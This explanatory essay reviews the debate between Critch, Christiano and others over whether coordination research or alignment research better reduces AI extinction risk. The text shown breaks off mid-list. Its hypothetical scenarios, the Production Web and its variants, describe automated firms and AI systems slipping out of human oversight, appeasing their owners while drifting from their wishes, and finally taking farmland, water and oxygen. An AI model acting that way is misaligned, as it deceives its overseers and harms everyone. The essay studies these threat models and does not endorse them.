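# Whether technical research on coordination among humans and institutions is valuable for AI safety

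## The research in question and what it is compared with

In the debate over AI safety, coordination research is technical work meant to help people and institutions reach agreements, keep them, check that others keep them, or make decisions as a group. It draws on computer science and economics, and its subjects include voting rules, incentive schemes and groups of learning programs. Some AI safety researchers think many more people should do this work, because companies and states will need to act together on AI. Others think a researcher does more good by getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend, or by working directly on laws and treaties. They disagree about marginal value, which is how much good additional effort would do given the effort already under way. Someone can therefore think coordination is very important and still advise a young computer scientist to work on something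 else.

### Coordination problems, alignment and existential safety

In a coordination problem, each party acts on its own incentives, and together they produce a result they all like less than another they could have reached. Fishing on a shared lake is a standard example. Each crew earns more by taking extra fish, whatever the other crews do, but when every crew does so, the stock collapses and they all earn less than they would have under a common limit. Explaining this to the crews does not fix it, because a crew that understands the problem can still gain by fishing more.

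Alignment research is work on getting an AI system to try to do what its user or developer wants. Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, distinguishes intent alignment, where the system tries to do what a person or institution wants, from impact alignment, where it succeeds. A diagnostic program that tries to find the right diagnosis but gets it wrong is intent aligned but not impact aligned. Critch, a mathematician who was then a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started much of the debate with this post.

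Existential safety means preventing AI from causing harm as grave as human extinction, however that harm comes about. Critch wanted a separate term because "AI safety" had become confusing. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he recalled hearing several people claim that the navigation of self-driving cars is not really AI safety, because they had been using the term as a euphemism for preventing extinction. On his account, ordinary safety deals with acute risks, where something goes wrong at a particular time and place. He sees existential safety as also having much in common with ethics, because the damage may build up over years as many parties interfere with one another.

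Alignment is a relation between an AI system and whoever it serves, while existential safety is an outcome for everybody. These definitions leave open how far alignment brings about existential safety. In a comment on Critch's post, Daniel Filan suggested that anyone who accepts the usual arguments about how hard powerful systems are to align should regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for existential safety.

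### Three technical fields

Computational social choice is the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one group decision. For example, nine colleagues are choosing where to have lunch. Four put the Thai restaurant first, three the Italian and two the Indian, and the two who prefer Indian rank Italian second. If they count only first choices, Thai wins with four votes. If they drop the least popular option and pass its votes to those voters' second choice, Italian wins by five to four. The winner can therefore depend on the voting rule even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Researchers in the field study what properties each rule has and whether a computer can work out the winner in a reasonable time.

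Mechanism design is the design of rules under which self-interested parties, each with private information, produce a desired result. For example, a parent can divide a cake between two children by having one cut it and the other choose first. The cutter expects to get the piece the other child leaves, so she has a reason to cut two pieces that she values equally. The parent doesn't need to know how much either child cares about the icing. Critch classes mechanism design under computational social choice, though he admits that people in the field may not see it that way, so his claims about computational social choice often cover mechanism design too.

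In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward next time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several such programs, called agents, whose actions affect each other's rewards, so the right behaviour for one agent keeps changing as the others learn. For example, simulated cars might meet at a narrow bridge, where each car gets more reward the sooner it crosses. Pushing ahead works well if the other cars have learned to give way, but badly if they have also learned to push.

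Critch says MARL experiments differ in three ways. The agents may share a goal, have partly conflicting goals, or be outright opponents. A single process may train all of them, or each may learn privately. They may or may not be able to send messages. He is most interested in agents that train separately, compete, and can communicate, because he expects AI systems from different institutions to interact under those conditions. No human takes part in the bridge example, which matters a great deal when the aim is to help humans agree.

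### Four uses of a researcher's time

A researcher who wants to reduce the danger from AI can choose from at least four kinds of work, which people in the debate often conflate.

A researcher can work on alignment. A typical project is preference learning, in which people compare samples of a system's behaviour and an algorithm infers from their judgments what to reward.

A researcher can study coordination among people and institutions. She might design a procedure through which citizens set rules for an AI company, or work on verification, which means methods for checking that a party keeps an agreement, ideally without exposing its secrets. Voters, firms and governments would use her results.

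Research on cooperation among AI agents is another option. A researcher might train negotiating programs from rival firms to settle instead of fighting in ways that hurt them all. This work may well be useful, but a program learning to share over a million rounds of reward is quite different from a ministry deciding whether to trust a foreign inspector.

Finally, she can leave technical research and work on institutions through law, diplomacy or policy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and David Krueger (2020), gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. An optimist can take this as evidence that people will manage powerful AI by similar means, without special technical preparation. For the pessimistic side, Critch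 and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic falls in the history of financial markets. They don't predict which side will prove right, and argue only that it is wise to work out the technical problems of many people using many AI systems before the world urgently needs the answers. This argument supports doing some of this research but doesn't establish how much.

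Some work belongs under more than one of these headings. The clearest example is interpretability research, which aims to make the reasoning of AI systems legible to humans. It looks like alignment research because developers want to understand their own systems. But Critch suspects that its most important use may be letting rival companies and nations see enough of each other's AI-heavy operations to cooperate and sign treaties. In the comments, Sammy Martin raised a similar point about MARL. He asked whether putting learning agents in a social dilemma and looking for the voting rule that gets them to cooperate isn't also computational social choice.

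The name of a field is a poor guide to a project's purpose, and evidence that one kind of work is valuable is weak evidence that another is. If simulated agents learn to cooperate under some rule, that doesn't establish that the same rule would help two governments. A successful treaty is evidence for the value of diplomacy, but only weak evidence for the value of mechanism design unless the diplomats needed a mechanism that they would otherwise have lacked.

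### Critch's sorting by humans and AI systems

The debate sorts research using a shorthand from Critch and Krueger, who used it to organise 29 research directions. They describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and the shorthand gives the number of humans followed by the number of AI systems. "Single/single" means one human stakeholder and one AI system, and "multi/single" means many stakeholders and one system. For his November 2020 post, Critch added categories with no humans and placed ten existing research areas in the scheme.

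| Humans / AI systems | Research areas that Critch places there |
| --- | --- |
| Zero/single | Robustness to changed conditions; agent foundations (the basic theory of decision-making agents) |
| Zero/multi | MARL |
| Single/single | Preference learning; side-effect minimisation; human-robot interaction; interpretability |
| Single/multi | None of the ten |
| Multi/single | Fairness in machine learning; computational social choice |
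| Multi/multi | Accountability in machine learning |

Critch assigns each area to the simplest arrangement it applies to, so the work may also be useful in settings with more parties. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a "single human" if it is internally aligned and organised well enough that the AI system can interact with it as if it were one person. They leave open the research question of when an institution meets this standard, which is awkward because much coordination research is about how a group of people comes to act as one.

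The scheme matters because of what Critch and Krueger call the multiplicity thesis. They argue that once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, the single/single situation is unlikely to last. Outsiders will want a share in controlling the system, and its creators may disagree about what to do with it, so one stakeholder becomes several. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and rival groups will have reasons to reproduce what they have seen, so one system becomes many. If that is right, techniques for one user and one system address only a temporary situation. The later situation may still not need new techniques, since existing firms, courts and legislatures might be able to handle it.

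The table also separates computational social choice (many humans and one AI system) from MARL (many AI systems and no humans), the two fields that people most often group together. Critch rated computational social choice much more helpful to existential safety. The table leaves out law and diplomacy because he was sorting areas of AI research, so it can't be used to judge whether a technical project is better than a non-technical one.

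### A game with two remedies

A simple game shows how alignment research and coordination research can address the same problem in different ways. Two developers are each about to release an AI system, and each chooses Careful (long testing before release) or Fast. If both choose Careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both choose Fast, each gets 2. If only one chooses Fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. These payoffs are illustrative.

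If the rival chooses Careful, each developer gets 4 by choosing Fast and 3 by choosing Careful. If the rival chooses Fast, each gets 2 by choosing Fast and 1 by choosing Careful. Fast is better in both cases, so both developers choose it and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had chosen Careful.

One coordination remedy would be an agreement among the developers with an enforced penalty of 1.5 for anyone who goes Fast. An alignment remedy would be for safety researchers to find techniques that make a Careful release worth 1.5 more to the developer, perhaps because testing becomes cheaper or the tested product works better.

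| One developer's payoffs | Rival is Careful: choose Careful / Fast | Rival is Fast: choose Careful / Fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| Penalty of 1.5 on Fast | 3 / 2.5 | 1 / 0.5 |
| Careful worth 1.5 more | 4.5 / 4 | 2.5 / 2 |

Under either remedy, each developer does better by choosing Careful, whatever its rival does. Both developers get a payoff of 3 with the penalty, which neither incurs, and 4.5 with the better techniques.

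Fast has an advantage of exactly 1 in the original game, so a remedy must be worth more than 1 to change the choice. A penalty of 1.5 is enough only if inspectors detect more than two in three Fast releases. If they detect half, the expected penalty is 0.75 and Fast is again the better choice. This is why verification comes up so often in the debate. The techniques need no inspector or agreement, but their benefit has to go to the Careful developer. If the same discovery also makes a Fast release worth 1.5 more, Fast keeps its advantage of 1 and both developers still choose it.

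The remedies can also be combined. A penalty of 0.6 and a technique worth 0.6 are each too weak alone, but together they add up to 1.2, and Careful becomes the better choice. The game therefore gives no general reason to prefer one line of research. The choice depends on which line can change the payoffs by the missing amount with fewer resources, and that depends on facts about laboratories and governments that no payoff table contains. The game also leaves out everyone except the two developers. If the public suffered most of the harm from accidents, so that each developer's payoff from a joint rush was 3.5, the developers would have no coordination problem between themselves. The problem would then be among a much larger group of people.

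### How the dispute arose

Critch and Krueger released their survey in mid-2020, and on 19 November Critch followed it with the AI Alignment Forum post that ranked research areas. He said about half of his motive for writing the post was a worry that progress in alignment, which usually concerns one human and one AI system, would not be enough for existential safety. He thought technical research could help mainly by preparing for "governance demands", his term for social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. Companies find such a demand harder to dismiss if researchers have already shown that it is feasible. He expected computational social choice to meet a future governance demand. He also called contributions to alignment generally unhelpful to existential safety.

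Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on learning from human preferences, objected in the comments. He argued that firms and governments could use aligned AI just as individuals could, and that AI systems acting for individuals could take part in existing markets and democracies. Where institutions needed to improve, he favoured improving them directly, through work that "will most likely not look like AI research", and making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society. He considered both very important, but neither felt to him much like computational social choice, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do them.

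*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), Critch's second post, was published on 31 March 2021. It described several concrete extinction scenarios, which the first post had lacked, including the "Production Web", a story about competing automated companies. A robust agent-agnostic process is a social process that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. One of his examples is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one person wanders off or the leaders change places with the stragglers. A more worrying example is a race in which companies cut their safety standards to keep up. Critch treated avoiding such processes as a problem of mechanism design, and recommended multi-agent systems and multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) as promising places for safety researchers to start.

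In his reply, Christiano agreed that the world would be better if people could more often reach deals that benefit both sides, and that AI work aimed at making cooperation easier can be worthwhile. But he thought that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to coordination among humans. He therefore considered it generally more valuable to improve coordination among existing humans and institutions, and to do research that engages closely with the difficulties they actually have, than to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice.

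This disagreement is narrower than a choice between alignment and coordination. Critch agreed that existing institutions are important, but replied that Christiano might be underestimating technical work directed at them. He gave blockchain contracts as an example of a technical insight that had changed how people cooperate, though he did not claim that they would save the world. He added that he was not asking Christiano to give up alignment. Christiano had read the posts as attempts to get junior researchers to change what they work on, and he hoped that seeing the argument in public would help them decide.

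## Whether aligned AI systems would still leave a dangerous failure of coordination

Even if alignment research succeeds, and every company and government has AI systems that try to do what it wants, that might not make anyone safe. In the game with two developers, both knew their own interests perfectly well and still ended up worse off than they needed to be. Critch thinks successful alignment would leave a serious risk of human extinction, while Christiano thinks it would basically remove the danger described in the stories Critch uses to make his case. If Critch is right, coordination research addresses a danger that alignment research can't, but if Christiano is right, the two are competing ways to reduce much the same danger.

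Critch argues mostly through stories, but his case comes down to four premises:

1. Competition rewards firms and states that hand decisions to AI systems, because the systems work faster and more cheaply than people.
2. A firm or state that holds back on its own loses ground to those that don't.
3. The process continues whichever firm takes which step, so reforming or closing one firm doesn't stop it.
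4. Aligning each AI system with its owner leaves the owners competing as before, so that doesn't stop the process either.

If all four are true, people could lose control of the economy and eventually die out, even if every AI system serves its owner.

### The Production Web

The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants. These assistants study a firm's cash flow and internal communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and settle quarrels without them. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

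The most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster than the rest and begin to trade heavily with one another. Some supply materials, some run utilities, and some can build almost anything with robots. Together they can keep operating without input from outside companies, and Critch calls this network the production web. One firm in it develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most firms in the web have replaced all their workers, who retire on generous terms.

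For a while people benefit, because the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. But the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, which has improved. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then use up or ruin resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

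Critch then describes variants of the story that end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies are spending and why. A few countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules too, or lose significance. Officials who want to shut down this web of companies would have to fight a civil war against it and everyone who depends on it. In a much faster variant, automated trading organisations are making deals with almost every major company by day 150, and they cover the Earth with factories in the second year.

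### What is supposed to keep the process going

The variants illustrate a robust agent-agnostic process, since the ending stays the same whoever takes which step. Critch thinks a control loop usually sustains such a process. A thermostat, for example, is a control loop that turns the heating on when the room cools, so the temperature recovers whatever let the cold in. In the Production Web, competitive pressure acts as the control loop. If one firm slows down to consult its staff, customers and investors move to faster firms, and overall production soon returns to its previous speed.

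Critch gives two explanations of the catastrophe, which he considers compatible. The first is that many agents contributed but none was mainly responsible, and the natural remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction. The second is that competition to produce gradually shut people out, and the remedy is to reduce the competition to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. He calls both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary", but suggests that the second may sometimes be easier, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

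The same post applies the idea to war. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each sets its system to retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people read the system's output and give the order themselves, with the same result. Better detectors would make this less likely, but the malfunction is fatal only because each country deters threats with threats. Critch connects this with what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call structural risk, which comes from the relationship between the parties rather than from a fault in any one of them. Here, the two countries deeply distrust each other and have no agreed way to de-escalate.

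These stories illustrate what a control loop would do, but they don't measure how strong it is. A thermostat with a weak heater won't warm a room with the window open. Critch acknowledges that more work is needed to establish what level of competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano's main objection, in the comments on the post, is that the firms in the Production Web end up acting against their own shareholders. The shareholders wanted wealth they could use, but the firms withhold the proceeds and finally let them suffocate. Christiano considers this a clear failure of single/single alignment, so he thinks the story can't show what would happen if single/single alignment succeeded.

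He asked what an aligned chief executive would do at each stage. He wanted to know why it wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading, and why, if food and oxygen were running short, an aligned system wouldn't work as hard to secure them as it works to secure electricity for its factories. He accepted that an aligned firm would automate fully, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible. But firms produce to give their owners something, and competition to produce doesn't determine what the owners do with the output. If the systems come to value production for its own sake, either somebody has failed to align them or a new goal has emerged from the network as a whole in a way Critch hasn't described.

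So progress on alignment would help even in the scenario the story describes. The boards accept less faithful systems because those systems are more competitive. If researchers made faithful systems cheaper or more capable, the boards would have less reason to compromise on faithfulness.

Christiano also objected to treating cooperation as the problem itself. In every one of these stories, he said, people want to cooperate to solve some other problem, and one can compare improving cooperation with working directly on that problem. He saw cooperation as one of several things that help people deal with problems in general, and noted that improving these things also makes future problems arrive sooner. Weighing that help against the earlier arrival of problems, he ranked better cooperation above bigger brains and below more accurate beliefs for people and institutions.

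Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, read the stories in much the same way. She added that the owner of an aligned but uncooperative AI system could ask it to design a cooperative one. She wanted more research on this, but thought that solving single/single alignment might be enough.

### The board that stops asking

Critch answered by describing the automated chief executive in more detail. At first it meets regularly with the board, which corrects it when it has misread their wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first more and more often. It may warn the directors that its decisions will drift from what they want, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree on it. On this account, the system follows its instructions throughout, and the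 danger arises because the boards fail to bargain successfully with each other.

His broader point was that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees but still called the chief executive misaligned. To him, a system that keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

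Another commenter offered Critch a small model in which two AI systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to their own control of resources. In equilibrium, they compete so ruthlessly that they ruin the Earth. For illustration, suppose a system that grabs resources gains 100 units, the other system loses 100, and the loss to human values is 10.

| One system's score | The other holds back | The other grabs |
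| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds back | 0 | −19 |
| It grabs | +1 | −18 |

Grabbing scores higher in both columns, so both systems grab and each scores −18, when each could have scored 0. Two systems that are 90 per cent aligned together produce a very bad result, as Critch would expect. But if the weight on resources falls from 0.1 to 0.09, a lone grab scores −0.1 and both systems hold back, so in this example slightly better alignment completely solves the problem. The commenter also doubted that a system built to do what its overseers would approve of would act this way, since they wouldn't approve.

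If the 0.1 comes from a flaw in training, alignment research can reduce it. But the owners may themselves care a little about having more than their rivals, in which case a perfectly aligned system will reproduce the 0.1 and the trap will remain. This seems to me the best argument for Critch's fourth premise. It requires owners who can foresee the outcome and still fail to reach a deal, but it doesn't require any firm to act against its shareholders.

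### The price of holding back

Christiano thinks that once alignment works, human values can be kept in the economy while giving up very little, which would make a deal easier to reach. He estimated that if one person saves 95 per cent of their income and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else saves 99 per cent, that person's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000 times larger. The loss is smaller in the simplest growth model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate. The person then keeps 10,000 raised to the power (0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 per cent, of their original share. But the loss is small only for someone who saves nearly as much as everyone else. In the same model, someone who saves 80 per cent keeps about 17 per cent of their original share, and someone who saves half keeps 1 per cent.

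Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, and about speed more than consumption. David Krueger, his co-author on the 2020 survey, makes a similar point in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. An organisation takes weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system left to run on its own might take milliseconds. Krueger expects that keeping people involved will put anyone who acts responsibly at an enormous disadvantage.

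Christiano's calculation includes what people consume but not the time they spend supervising AI systems. He can answer that a properly aligned system wouldn't need the supervision. A system that takes its owner's property unless the owner checks on it every day is misaligned by his standard. So how much people give up by holding back depends a good deal on whether alignment research can produce systems that stay faithful when nobody is checking, or only systems that stay faithful with regular correction.

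Critch also tried to explain why power-seeking organisations would win even against rivals who invest just as heavily. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. A business culture focused only on efficiency develops in one of them, too gradually to alarm either country's leaders. It makes that country more productive, and the other copies it to keep up. Wei Dai had suggested that groups with uniform values coordinate better, so Critch expected the efficiency-focused parts of both countries to cooperate with each other and overwhelm the rest of society.

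Christiano asked for a concrete example of that cooperation. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese firms would lose out to one that sold it, and that selling it would also be better for the United States. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the firms would bargain better than governments with equally good AI systems.

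### Whether governments with honest advisers would act

Carl Shulman, who has written on the economics of advanced AI, argued in the same discussion that governments would have the power and the motive to prevent a catastrophe. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined annual output of over $40 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. Such governments regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than extinction. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe would tell leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. Only a handful of governments would need to agree, and they could give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders are protecting their own lives, and contrasted it with climate policy. He acknowledged that this could change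 if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

Critch remained less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction this century from a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single AI power. Shulman granted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

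Another participant suggested a version of the war story in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk. Leaders delegate military decisions to AI systems that are mostly intent aligned but bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger commitments, the leaders accept, and events then move too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems that couldn't forecast the result. The reply was that leaders might see the systems outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume that they were good at this one too. Of the stories, this is the most convincing example of intent alignment not being enough. But the failure comes from the systems' incompetence, so better forecasting might be as effective as a better treaty in preventing it.

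### Shah's observation that both failures are needed

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the debate for his newsletter, compared the Production Web with a failure story by Christiano. He thought that each story depended on both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither story would seem very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe.

Suppose the chance of a serious alignment failure is 40 per cent, and the chance that people then fail to coordinate in response is 50 per cent. The chance of catastrophe by this route is 20 per cent, and halving either figure reduces it to 10 per cent. Shah's observation therefore doesn't favour either kind of research until we know which figure is easier to halve.

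Critch said that he agreed with Shah. This concedes more than it may seem to, because if the Production Web needs a serious alignment failure, it can't also illustrate the claim that alignment doesn't stop the process. The two positions are compatible only if the alignment failure is the gradual slippage that the boards tolerate. Critch had already told Christiano that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", rather than cooperation itself, and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought this meant they broadly agreed.

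Partial progress on alignment may be an exception to the arithmetic. In his talk, Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes very useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the temptation to deploy it is strongest then. His example is a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, nearly all of them strangers to the developer. A million independent gambles of this kind would have about a 63 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Krueger concludes that safety is a common good, in which each developer has too little incentive to invest. His example doesn't apply to a system known to be fully aligned, but it suggests that coordination matters a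 great deal until developers have one.

### Kosoy's three outcomes

So far the argument has been about catastrophes that nobody wants. In an earlier comment on Critch's 2020 post, Kosoy proposed a way to include outcomes that a few people do want. She distinguished alignment between one system and one user from what she called social alignment, meaning alignment between AI systems as a whole and society as a whole, and asked what happens if either falls behind AI capabilities.

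| What keeps pace with AI capabilities | Whom the systems serve | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither kind of alignment | Nobody | A future with almost nothing of value to people |
| Alignment with single users only | A small part of the population | A minority with absolute power, or wars between factions |
| Both kinds of alignment | Society as a whole | A good future for everyone |

Kosoy thought the outcomes probably improve from top to bottom, though she could imagine rule by a few being worse than a future with no value. She read Critch as recommending social alignment as the main focus, and wasn't fully convinced.

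Christiano doubted that the middle outcome had much to do with the research Critch was promoting. He also suspected that Critch was more worried about futures in which nobody gets what they want. Kosoy replied that the most natural way to serve everyone would be an AI system that collects and combines everyone's preferences, which would require good theories of preference aggregation and mechanism design. Christiano considered this an unlikely route to a good future. Even if states controlled AI systems aligned with them, he didn't expect an aggregation procedure run by the AI to replace the state, and he thought it probably shouldn't.

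Kosoy answered that a lot depends on how capability grows with spending. If one very expensive system outclasses all others, whoever controls it has all the power, so it must either be democratic by design or have very secure controls on who can use it. If capability grows more evenly with spending, corporations and governments can buy more of it than everyone else, until the rest of the population becomes irrelevant. She thought only regulation could prevent this, and compared it to the state's monopoly on violence. Between these extremes, with many powerful systems but far fewer than there are people, she saw less need to align one system with many users, though the systems would still have to be good at solving coordination problems with each other.

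Krueger arrives at two similar outcomes by asking what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. People would exploit flaws in laws and customs that they aren't clever enough to exploit now, and the result might resemble anarchy unless the change was smooth enough for norms to adapt. If only the head of an AI company woke up smarter, power would become extremely concentrated. The first case corresponds to AI systems that obey their users, and the second to systems that obey their developer.

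Rule by a few isn't a coordination problem in the sense used here, because the few prefer it to the alternatives. A better bargaining procedure does much less for people who have nothing left to bargain with than for people who would all gain from a deal.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, is about how most people might come to have nothing to bargain with. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system plotting to take power. They use the word "aligned" for institutions as well as AI systems, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

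On this account, people keep institutions aligned in two ways. They exert explicit control by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought to function, which gives them an implicit reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. This second influence is easy to overlook, on this account, because nobody has seen institutions run without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. The economy serves people largely because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

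If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. In the paper's simplified model, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years would give workers little warning.

Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues offer a historical comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can pay less attention to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might do the same. It could also automate its police and army, which would remove the risk of their refusing an order.

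According to the paper, people will probably notice some of this, but the obvious remedies could backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. The income protects people from the market but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer relies on them. If the state also protects them from manipulative AI-generated media, it gains power over what they read. Companies meanwhile have more and more money to lobby against both policies. Countries that give up some of the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence may fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in countries where people have the least influence. Such interventions therefore depend on international coordination, and according to the paper, limits on AI influence would probably serve mostly as stopgaps.

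They state that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, since society can drift away from human interests while each system follows its local instructions. This is Critch's fourth premise, supported by a different argument. Christiano replied to the Production Web that aligned firms would look after their shareholders. However, most people's influence rests on their work, and a firm can be entirely faithful to its shareholders while making everyone else's work worthless. His reply applies only to people who own AI systems or live under governments that will share the proceeds.

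The wider claim, that nearly everybody including the owners would lose control, is harder to support. In online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that the problem wouldn't be existential if single/single alignment were solved. People would consult their wise and loyal AI advisers, the critic reasoned, so large classes of problems would be unlikely to go unsolved. The critic made a possible exception for problems that take coordination to solve, which leaves much of Critch's claim open.

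A defender of the paper asked who would be seeking this advice, and whether an AI system could sensibly be called both wise and aligned with a single user. An adviser might also tell people that they needed to reform their government on a massive scale, but be unable to help them do it. Others asked whether the paper's concern was that some people wouldn't get a loyal AI representative, or that people would lose control even if everyone had one. The answer matters for research priorities, because the first worry is about access to AI and the second is about how institutions work. Another reader wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for the empirical claims, like that in the passage on rentier states.

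### Whether people would resist

These accounts also assume that opposition fails. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios for this on sociological grounds. He says that in these scenarios each harm makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts the process. In his view, technologies have always provoked organised responses, so we should expect movements against AI, countermovements, and countries that take different approaches.

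Jedlička stresses that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their power may act long before it does. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

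This bears on the premise that the process continues no matter who takes each step. A reader of the Production Web had similarly objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy will always adopt the most efficient method. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against them. Jedlička is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest, strikes and revolution and give reasons to think that AI would weaken each of them. But those reasons apply mainly to a late stage, when the state has automated its police and employers no longer need workers. People who object early can still vote and strike. Jedlička's argument is conceptual and draws on historical analogies, so it gives no estimate of how often resistance would succeed, and resistance might itself lead to serious conflict. Still, his argument makes a smooth slide into disempowerment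 look less likely than the scenarios suggest.

### The premise that divides them

Critch and Christiano disagree mainly about the fourth premise, that aligning each AI system with its owner leaves the dangerous process running. Christiano accepts that competition rewards automation, and expects aligned firms to automate as fully as any others. He also thinks that holding back would sacrifice little, but only if alignment succeeds. The premise looks weak for the Production Web, because in that story the shareholders' own systems serve them badly. It is stronger where owners want conflicting things, as in an arms race, and where the people at risk don't own the systems. In an arms race, whether it holds depends on whether rival owners would still fail to reach an agreement when they have honest advice and know what they stand to lose.

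## Whether missing techniques are what holds institutions back

Critch's case for technical research assumes that missing techniques are often the obstacle to agreement, and several people who read his 2020 post doubted that. Two rivals may know exactly what they stand to lose in a race and still fail to agree. A researcher can help them only if they lack something that research produces. For example, if they want to slow down but can't check each other's data centres, an engineer may be able to build a way to check, but better engineering won't do much if each of them would rather win.

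### From a published method to a legal standard

Critch thinks research can improve safety mainly by supporting governance demands, such as demands that AI be fair or not drive humanity extinct. When researchers publish in advance a method that meets such a demand, companies find the demand harder to dismiss and lawmakers find it easier to turn into a rule. Critch calls this "legitimizing" the demand and considers it the most important work a computer scientist can do for existential safety.

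The argument relies on the fact that legislators and professional bodies rarely require what looks technically out of reach. If the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, a large company can claim, perhaps sincerely, that nobody could comply. The claim is weaker if the algorithms are one year away, and if they already exist, the company can still make it, but less easily. A company can also make a demand legitimate by meeting it while its competitors insist that nobody can.

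Critch added the condition that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even when this would support a good demand, because people would then stop trusting claims about what is feasible.

He scored research areas from 1 to 10 for their helpfulness to existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability and accountability in machine learning got 8, computational social choice 7 and fairness 6. Multi-agent reinforcement learning got 2, and preference learning, a central part of alignment research, got 1. He thought fairness and interpretability research met demands that people were already making, and that computational social choice would meet a future demand, which he considered even more important.

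### The algorithmic social contract

That future demand was for what Critch calls an algorithmic social contract, meaning whatever broadly agreed principles people expect algorithms to obey in relation to society. He expected the need for one to arise as follows:

1. Companies learn to build powerful AI systems that they can align with individual users, and come under economic and political pressure to sell them rather than keep them.
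2. The systems therefore spread widely, in what he calls the "alignment revolution".
3. Society becomes much harder to understand, so people lose track of important developments and can no longer hold the world economy to account.
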